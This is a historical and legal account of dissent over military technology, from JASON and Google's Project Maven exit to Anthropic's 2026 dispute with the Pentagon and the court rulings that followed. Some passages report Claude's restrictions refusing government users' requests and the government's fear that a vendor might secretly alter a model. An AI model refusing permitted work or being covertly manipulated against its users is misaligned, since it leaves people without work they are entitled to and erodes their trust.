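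Parnas had more to lose, because he had a security clearance and more than a decade of Navy work. He expected to lose all his military contracts as soon as he spoke out and was surprised when he didn't. He had attacked a single programme run by one office, and his work came from the Navy, which had its own reasons for wanting reliable software. By January 1987 he no longer wanted contracts with the American military, which he thought was not "a force for security in the world". He still wouldn't rule out weapons work for a small democracy that threatened nobody.

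## Advisory panels after the Cold War and Google's exit from Project Maven, 2001 to 2025

In 1985 a computer scientist such as Parnas could judge a weapons programme from his own experience and quit when he thought it hopeless. By 2017 the Pentagon wanted AI that could interpret drone video, and a few companies employed most of the engineers and owned most of the computers it needed. One of them, Google, took the job, gave it up after its employees protested, and was back in favour with the Pentagon within a few years. Meanwhile, it was becoming easier for officials to drop the panels of independent scientists.

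### Two panels lose their sponsors

After George W. Bush became president in January 2001, the State Department dismissed its entire arms control advisory board, which Richard Garwin chaired. Garwin's account in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed* (2001) includes no official reason for the dismissal. According to the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2006), John Bolton, the under secretary for arms control, told Garwin there would be a new board. The new board first met on 30 January 2006, with different members, and was chaired by former senator Fred Thompson.

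The five-year gap does not look like ordinary turnover, though dismissing everyone soon after an election does. In December 2001 Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Garwin had defended for decades, and his officials evidently saw no need for outside technical advice on such questions. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, abolished its outside committee in June 2003, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *National Nuclear Security Administration Panel Dismissed* (2003). Garwin himself was not in disgrace, since Bush presented him with the National Medal of Science that November.

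JASON lost its Pentagon contract in 2019. The Pentagon's research office had funded the group through a five-year contract with MITRE, which managed it, and other agencies could order studies under the same contract. The office began arranging a new contract in November 2018 but cancelled the competition on 28 March 2019, three days before the old contract ran out. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) quotes an official who could explain the contract in detail but didn't know why the office had ended it.

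The Pentagon told Defense News (2019) that it now needed one study instead of several and that the change made "the most economic sense". *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO, put JASON's cost at about $7 million a year. The Pentagon's budget that year covered as much in a little over five minutes, so saving money is a weak explanation. Aftergood saw a wider trend of agencies limiting independent advice. But a former intelligence official told Defense News that people were looking for a nefarious motive where there was none. The official had come across one JASON study in more than a decade, and thought its findings didn't match reality.

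An earlier dispute is better evidence that JASON's independence annoyed its sponsors. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wanted to appoint three new members, although JASON had always chosen its own. DARPA and JASON disagreed publicly, and the Pentagon moved the group's funding to the research office that dropped it in 2019.

NNSA kept JASON going because it needed the group for a study of how the plutonium in warheads ages. In June 2019 it paid $5 million for eight months of work, as ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019) reported. Congress then ordered the Pentagon, according to Lobner, a writer who followed the affair, to make its own arrangement with the group, and the Pentagon did so. In HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a contract notice from May 2026, officials described a group of about 70 scholars, up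 from about 40 in 2019, and sought an organisation to manage it after MITRE's contract ended that August. JASON survived, as Garwin had in the 1970s, because it had more than one customer.

JASON was good at judging whether an idea could work. Peter Zimmerman, a former arms control official, recalled paying the group $20,000 to review a "hafnium bomb", supposedly a hand grenade with the power of a small nuclear weapon. Its scientists found fatal flaws, and Congress soon killed the programme. JASON studied AI in the same way, but a few dozen professors who meet in the summer can't build an AI system for the military and keep it running.

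### What Google did for Project Maven

Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, started Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with the memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (Department of Defense, 2017). American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The department said its workforce was overwhelmed by data, including millions of hours of video, and wanted software to recognise 38 classes of objects that mattered in the fight against Islamic State.

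Companies already used the same method to sort photographs. People label the trucks and buildings in a set of images, and engineers train a program on those images until it can find similar objects in new footage. The program highlights the objects for an analyst, who decides what they are and whether to report them. Commanders used analysts' findings to decide whom to strike, so Maven's software would help them kill people, perhaps with fewer mistakes, although it did not choose targets or fire weapons.

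Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, so that its name stayed out of public records. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quoted Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, telling colleagues that Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. She expected spending on the programme to reach $250 million a year. She also wrote that the Pentagon was speeding up the security certification of Google's cloud service, which she called "priceless", and linked Maven to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud. That plan led to JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google's cloud business, warned that the subject was "red meat to the media". Black expected the news to get out and suggested that Google announce it on its own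 terms, but Google didn't.

Google's engineers had close contact with the military. In October 2017 a team visited Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would start testing the software the following June. Such access lets a contractor shape how a system works. According to Google's internal timeline, the engineers were considering how to take on "more challenging use-cases" for the customer, which suggests they were using their access to make the software more useful rather than to limit it.

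### The letter and the decision

Google's employees learned of the contract early in 2018, and reporters revealed it in March. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reprints parts of the letter that employees then signed. They wrote, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked the company to cancel Maven and to promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They also argued that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent.

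The signature count ranges from just over 3,000 to just over 4,000, depending on the date. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees, so fewer than one in twenty signed. About a dozen resigned, and Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. A New York Times report, reprinted in the Bend Bulletin as *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018), put the number at "a handful".

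A dozen resignations would not normally trouble a company of Google's size, but the report also found that many of its top AI researchers worried that Maven was a first step towards lethal uses. They were scarce in 2018 and could easily find work at a rival, so Google was afraid of losing people it could not replace. This fits the argument in *Taking Voice Seriously* that leaders listen to members who can leave easily. Kistiakowsky's colleagues on the Vietnam barrier could leave easily too, but the Pentagon had engineers ready to replace them.

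On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it ended in March 2019. She said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Android Authority's *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash* (2018). So there is little doubt that the protest caused the decision, which is rare in this history. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that the contract had been part of Greene's own push to sell cloud services to the government.

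Six days later Pichai, Google's chief executive, published the company's AI Principles. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". This was less than the employees had asked for, and in the same post Google said that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. It was also unclear whether the rules would have excluded Maven, since its software labelled video and the managers who would interpret the rules had insisted that the work was not "offensive".

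Officials had reasons for thinking that Google had behaved badly. Robert Work argued that the software might have saved American lives. Google had also announced an AI research centre in Beijing in December 2017, and General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in March 2019 that the company's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military, which Google denied. There was also a fair humanitarian case for Maven, since an analyst with better software should be less likely to mistake a family's car for a militant's truck. But commanders could also use the time saved to strike more often, and Google had no say over how they used it.

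### Maven without Google

The protest barely slowed the project. A month after the contract became public, the Pentagon gave Maven another $100 million. In March 2019 Kent Walker, a senior vice-president at Google, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that another technology company, which he didn't name, would take over the work. Google stopped writing the software, but Walker said the new company would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud computing service. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved this.

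Later that month The Intercept (2019) linked Maven to Anduril, a new defence company. Palantir, a data analysis company, eventually became the main contractor. It built the Maven Smart System, which shows information from drones, satellites and other sensors on one screen and helps officers move from finding a target to assigning a weapon. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, found that an American army corps using the system could do targeting work with about 20 people that took some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*, the project began with $70 million, and the Pentagon credits it with helping to find targets for American air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024.

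In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract for the system worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit by $795 million. Spread over five years, the new limit comes to about $250 million a year, the figure Black had predicted in 2017. Google had given up real business, but that annual amount was about 0.2 per cent of its 2017 revenue of $110 billion.

The employees kept Google's engineers out of one part of drone warfare for several years, but they did not keep AI out of drone warfare, because other companies could clearly do the work. Some of them wanted only to keep Google's engineers out, for the same reason that Scotten refused to sign a motion he knew another prosecutor would file.

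### What Google lost and got back

Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI in October 2018. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI Principles and it lacked the security certifications for parts of the contract. Maven had been helping Google get certified, so leaving Maven may have hurt its chances in both respects. *Lawmakers to Trump* (Superville and O'Brien, 2019) reported that Amazon and Microsoft were the only finalists by July 2019. Microsoft won, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021. Google was one of the four companies that shared the replacement contract.

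| Date | Military work | Google's part |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Project Maven | $15 million over 18 months; left in March 2019 |
| October 2018 | JEDI, up to $10 billion | Withdrew from the competition |
| May 2020 | Cloud management for the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology | Won a contract worth at least $1 million |
| December 2022 | Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, up to $9 billion | One of four suppliers |
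| July 2025 | Advanced AI for the Pentagon | One of four suppliers, each with a contract worth up to $200 million |
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil, an AI service for Pentagon staff | Supplied the first model, Gemini |

The Pentagon did not punish Google in any lasting way. In November 2019 Walker told a conference in Washington that leaving Maven had been a decision about one contract, not a refusal to work with the military. Greene had left by then, and her successor, Thomas Kurian, came from Oracle and wanted government customers. The Pentagon had good reason to welcome Google back, because it wanted several competing cloud suppliers and few companies were big enough.

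### Google's people on the advisory panels

Executives with ties to Google also kept their places as advisers. Eric Schmidt, who had run the company for ten years and remained a technical adviser to Alphabet until 2020, chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside technologists that the Pentagon had set up in 2016. He remained chairman for two years after the protest. Milo Medin, a Google vice-president, was also a member. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Schmidt became its chairman, with Work, Maven's founder, as his deputy. Andrew Moore, who ran AI for Google's cloud business, was one of the fifteen commissioners.

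But these men had not led the protest, and Schmidt had spent years urging the Pentagon to use more AI. Their seats are evidence that the government didn't hold the company's refusal against its executives, but we can't infer from them whether it would have listened to the employees who signed the letter.

The commission's final report, in March 2021, urged the Pentagon to be ready for AI by 2025. The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They thought such weapons could be lawful if people authorised their use, and doubted that Russia or China would obey a ban that nobody could verify. They also asked the United States to declare that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Moscow and Beijing. In 2022 the Biden administration committed to keeping a human in control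 of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in 2024 Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep that control. The commission may have helped, although American commanders already wanted humans to make the decision.

### Whether the protest shaped the Pentagon's AI principles

In the summer of 2018, soon after Google's decision, Pentagon leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for military AI. The board held public meetings at universities and took comments from critics. It recommended five principles in October 2019, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them with small changes in February 2020. They require military AI to be:

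- responsible, so that people stay answerable for how the military develops and uses it;
- equitable, which means taking deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias;
- traceable, so that staff understand how the system was built and how it works;
- reliable, with a defined use and testing for that use;
- governable, so that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The timing suggests that the protest influenced the Pentagon's AI principles. The Pentagon wanted to hire engineers and companies who had just watched Google leave, and published principles gave it something to show them. Jack Shanahan, the general who had led Maven, later treated the affair as an early warning that the department had explained itself badly. But technology companies and governments around the world were drawing up AI principles in 2018 and 2019, so the Pentagon would probably have written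 some without the protest, though perhaps later and with fewer public meetings.

The protest had less effect on the principles' content. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive had required that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" when they used autonomous weapons. The letter's signatories wanted Google to stay out of war, whereas the Pentagon assumed that it would use AI in war and listed conditions for doing so. The principles ban no weapon, but they gained some force in January 2023, when the Pentagon revised the directive to require that autonomous weapons comply with them. If the protest sped up the principles' adoption, the employees had a small influence on military policy, though most of them had not asked for that policy.

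### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of AI applications it would not pursue, ending a promise about weapons that had lasted six years and eight months. In Google's *Responsible AI*, James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead". They argued that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google now promised to weigh benefits against risks case by case and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Under these rules it could accept another project like Maven if its managers thought the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

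Google's argument had merit. Russia and Ukraine were using AI to guide drones, China was building military AI, and an elected government has a better claim than a company's managers to decide how to defend a country. But Work had made much the same case in 2018, and Google still chose not to renew the contract.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had dropped its own blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and that November Meta and Anthropic had opened their models to American defence agencies. If Google had still refused military work in early 2025, it would have been alone among the leading American AI companies, and the work would have gone to its rivals. The new principles also appeared a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration (Fortune, 2025), though nobody has shown that the two were connected.

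The employees had also lost much of their power. Meredith Whittaker, one of the organisers of the 2018 protest, left in 2019 after accusing Google of retaliating against her, which it denied. Google cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023, and in April 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government. That May, about 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. They made up about 5 per cent of DeepMind's staff, roughly the share of Google's employees who had signed in 2018, but this time the company kept the contracts.

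Pichai, who published the pledge, was still chief executive when Google deleted it, so a change of leader doesn't explain the reversal. Only Kistiakowsky could have withdrawn his own refusal, but Google's depended on managers who had given way to their staff in 2018 and no longer had to. The company had never put the pledge into a contract or its charter, so no employee could enforce it. By the end of 2025 Pentagon staff were using Gemini, and in 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work.

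## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response, 2025 to 2026

Google left Project Maven and was selling to the Pentagon again within about a year. Anthropic, by contrast, asked in early 2026 to keep supplying the military with its AI model, Claude, under a contract that ruled out two uses. The Pentagon rejected those terms and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets it keep a supplier's products out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. According to Anthropic, no American company had received that label before.

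### A supplier with two exceptions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a top-secret clearance. In July 2025 Anthropic and Google each signed an agreement worth up to $200 million, and Anthropic's was to run for two years. Anthropic says it was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, where the military used them to analyse intelligence, plan operations and run cyber operations.

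Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules to let the Pentagon use Claude for some things that ordinary customers couldn't, including offensive cyber operations. Throughout, it kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of fully autonomous weapons. These bans were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the prompts.

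Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits on different grounds in a public statement on 26 February. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to the country's defence. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on making them reliable. He objected to mass surveillance itself. American agencies can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a picture of anyone's life. A contract that allowed every lawful use would therefore allow this too.

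Anthropic's refusal was far narrower than that of Google's employees, who had wanted their company out of war altogether. It also protected only Americans, since Anthropic supported using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence.

### Three months of emails

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil service. The Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans.

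Amodei then argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Their messages, which the litigation made public at the end of June 2026, run from 4 December to 4 March. They traded draft contract language, and Lin found the exchange respectful throughout. On 15 January Amodei explained that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department's principle of lawful use. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. Up to this point Anthropic was dissenting carefully from the inside.

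Both sides were also arguing in public. In a memo on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. One section was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The order applied to all suppliers, not only Anthropic. That month Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI for surveillance and weapons, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Anonymous sources described the negotiations to reporters, and both Amodei and Michael complained about the coverage.

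On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, and force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits.

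Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He called the two threats contradictory because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as essential. An army can depend on a product whose maker it distrusts, so the threats weren't quite contradictory, but Hegseth had said nothing at the meeting about Claude being unsafe or insecure.

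### The designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that was trying to dictate how the military fights. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

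Agencies with no part in the dispute complied within days. The Treasury, the State Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cut off or suspended Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used it.

Michael's four-page memo, which Lin said contained the government's whole rationale, is dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth's post. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received a letter announcing the designation on 4 March, but the government disclosed the determination documents only after the company sued. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and extended the ban to defence contracts. Hegseth also had to notify committees of Congress. The law allows a designation only if no less intrusive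 measure is reasonably available, but neither his letters to the committees nor anything else in the record described what milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

On 2 March Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, but on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Michael's memo explained how a difficult negotiation had turned into such a threat. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law and had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He also wrote that the company had used the talks for its own publicity and become increasingly hostile in the press. Finally, he said that during active military operations its leaders had questioned a use of Claude that the existing terms clearly permitted.

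Two of these charges rest on less than their wording suggests. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a meeting on 4 December, where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. The questioning was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had confirmed before the designation that the company did not object to it.

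### What each side could fairly argue

The Pentagon had a serious worry about relying on a tool that someone else could limit. Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles that the company chooses, and an officer can't inspect a model to learn in advance everything it will refuse. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute had then arisen over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation already under way. Even a short dispute like that could be disastrous in combat. Anthropic's offer to take calls about exceptions would not have reassured a commander, who would have had to reach the company in the middle of a battle.

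A better contract would not have removed the worry entirely either. Government lawyers argued that, whatever terms the company signed, it might secretly change a future model to reflect its own moral judgements. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump research group, supported the Pentagon in court. His *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier reserving control over lawful military uses. Unlike an elected president, Amodei does not answer to voters for how the military fights.

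Anthropic replied that saboteurs hide what they are doing, whereas it had written its limits into contracts that the Pentagon had accepted. It also gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. A deployed model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and its main remaining argument was distrust of the company.

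The government's lawyers relied heavily on a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where Claude had rejected some prompts. These refusals were less alarming than they sound, because the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The Pentagon's argument justifies ending the contract, and Anthropic never disputed its right to do so. But the argument doesn't justify the order Hegseth announced on 27 February, which would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to do its accounts, even though no soldier's safety depended on that.

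### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had invoked two laws, and Congress had assigned all challenges under one of them to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic brought its other claims in Lin's court in California.

| | Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on the Pentagon's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
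| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Actions reviewed | The designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
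| Notice to Anthropic | Due before the penalty | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Anthropic won most of its claims | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

The law Lin ruled on fits Anthropic badly. Congress passed it because it feared attacks through a globalised technology industry, and in its 2012 instructions the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. She also ruled that the law did not let Hegseth stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

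The 2018 law is broader, and Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read it that way. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On this reading, a supplier can be a risk without being hostile. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law concerned suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data, and that its history was about hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular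 overreach'*).

Both readings have support in the text. In the definition, "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, "maliciously" adding unwanted functions, and extracting data, which suggests that Congress meant similarly underhand acts. But Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, and Katsas could reasonably take the change as deliberate. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's record pointed to different threats.

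The appeals judges were also more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April they had refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the litigation, quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. In September Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Trump had appointed both judges in the majority, but party doesn't fully explain the split, because a Republican president had also appointed Henderson.

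On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) predicted that it would agree to a rehearing. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

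### Whether a quiet refusal would have cost less

The same First Amendment applied in both cases, so the difference between the two laws doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the penalties, and then whether the government would have imposed the penalties without them. Government lawyers answered that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term without speaking publicly.

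Lin had good grounds for doubting it. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years while clearing Anthropic for secret work and praising Claude. The record contains no mention of a supply-chain risk before the dispute reached the newspapers. Trump and Hegseth announced their penalties the day after Amodei's public refusal and attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric. Michael's memo listed hostility in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. Officials can fairly dislike a negotiating partner who argues through the press, just as presidents dislike advisers who do, but Hegseth had also been making his own side of the negotiations public.

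The meeting of 24 February supports the appeals court's view. Hegseth made his threat there in private, two days before Amodei's statement, and his only condition was that Anthropic accept the contract term. Anthropic missed the deadline, and he carried out the threat. A company that had kept silent would have faced the same January directive and probably the same deadline.

Anthropic would therefore almost certainly have lost its Pentagon contract even if it had refused the term quietly, and it might well have received a designation too. The publicity better explains the penalties that had little to do with military systems. Without it, Trump would have had no obvious reason to order the Treasury and Veterans Affairs to drop Claude, and Hegseth would have gained little by forbidding contractors to buy Claude for unrelated work. In Oppenheimer's case, too, the formal question was whether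 the government could trust him, and some of the people deciding it were angry with him for other reasons.

### What Anthropic lost

The 180 days allowed in March ran out on 1 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to finish by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the work on Palantir's Maven Smart System had moved months earlier. Replacing Claude took longer than the Pentagon had planned, but Hegseth was right that other companies could supply what it needed.

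Michael conceded that relying on a single model, whoever made it, had been a mistake. He also said that officers using Maven liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. He had an obvious interest in saying so. Another official told Vincent that Claude, on a home computer, did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the official attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build AI agents, so the remark is weak evidence about whether the replacement models were worse.

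The effect on contractors spread well beyond classified work. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the risks of dealing with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to defence. Trade associations told Lin that their members had seen contracts end and partnerships freeze. Lin suspended the government's penalties on 26 March and struck them down in August, but the designation under the 2018 law survived. After the appeals ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)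 that the ruling had left contractors less certain about what could count as a risk.

Nobody outside Anthropic has measured how much money the company lost. Anthropic told Lin that if all the restrictions stayed in force, its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers would fall by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". In September Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's claim that it had already lost billions in business. The true figure may be lower, because Anthropic needed to show serious harm to win its lawsuits and Lin's injunction blocked the broadest restrictions after a month. Even a small fraction of the claimed loss would exceed the 2025 agreement's maximum of $100 million a year, and Google gave up far less than Anthropic when it left Maven.

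### What access it kept

Anthropic lost most of its standing at the Pentagon but not in the rest of the government. On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, it announced that it would provide its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access and helped national security customers secure critical software at no charge. On 17 April Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials. According to news reports from around then, cited by Lin, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using it. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Claude only weeks before, and the National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon.

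Lin took this as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage. It also suggests that officials will overlook a quarrel when they want something badly enough, as Kissinger did when Garwin brought him a better spy satellite. The Pentagon could get a general-purpose model from several companies, but Mythos was apparently harder to replace.

Anthropic also had prominent supporters outside government. The appeals court's opinion lists fifteen outside briefs supporting the company, including one from former defence secretary Leon Panetta and others from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of Google and OpenAI. It lists one supporting the government, from Thayer. The briefs for Anthropic did not persuade the panel, but few objectors have had the support of so many former leaders of the institution they opposed.

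Relations with the administration were still bad in the summer. In June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, and developers in India lost access overnight. Constantin mentions the order as an example of how quickly access can disappear and does not connect it to the Pentagon dispute. Without better evidence of a link, the order shouldn't be counted as a consequence of the refusal.

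By September, administration officials publicly disagreed about Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic," and added that it had done what the government asked. He almost certainly did not mean the Pentagon's contract term, which Anthropic still had not accepted. The next day Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported that personality differences under Amodei's leadership had worsened the company's clash with the administration. The company had been giving another co-founder, Tom Brown, a larger role in its dealings with the White House.

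## What companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms could change, 2026

On 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Google did the same in April, and by early May eight companies had signed such agreements. They kept the access that Anthropic lost, so they are the best available comparison for its refusal. OpenAI won some limits, but it got the most useful ones only after a public outcry. Google accepted weaker limits.

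### What OpenAI got in writing

*Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) listed three uses the company would not allow: mass surveillance inside the United States, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" score. Anthropic had just lost its Pentagon business over the first two. OpenAI told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and asked officials to settle with Anthropic and offer every AI company the same terms. Hegseth signed the designation three days after OpenAI published the document.

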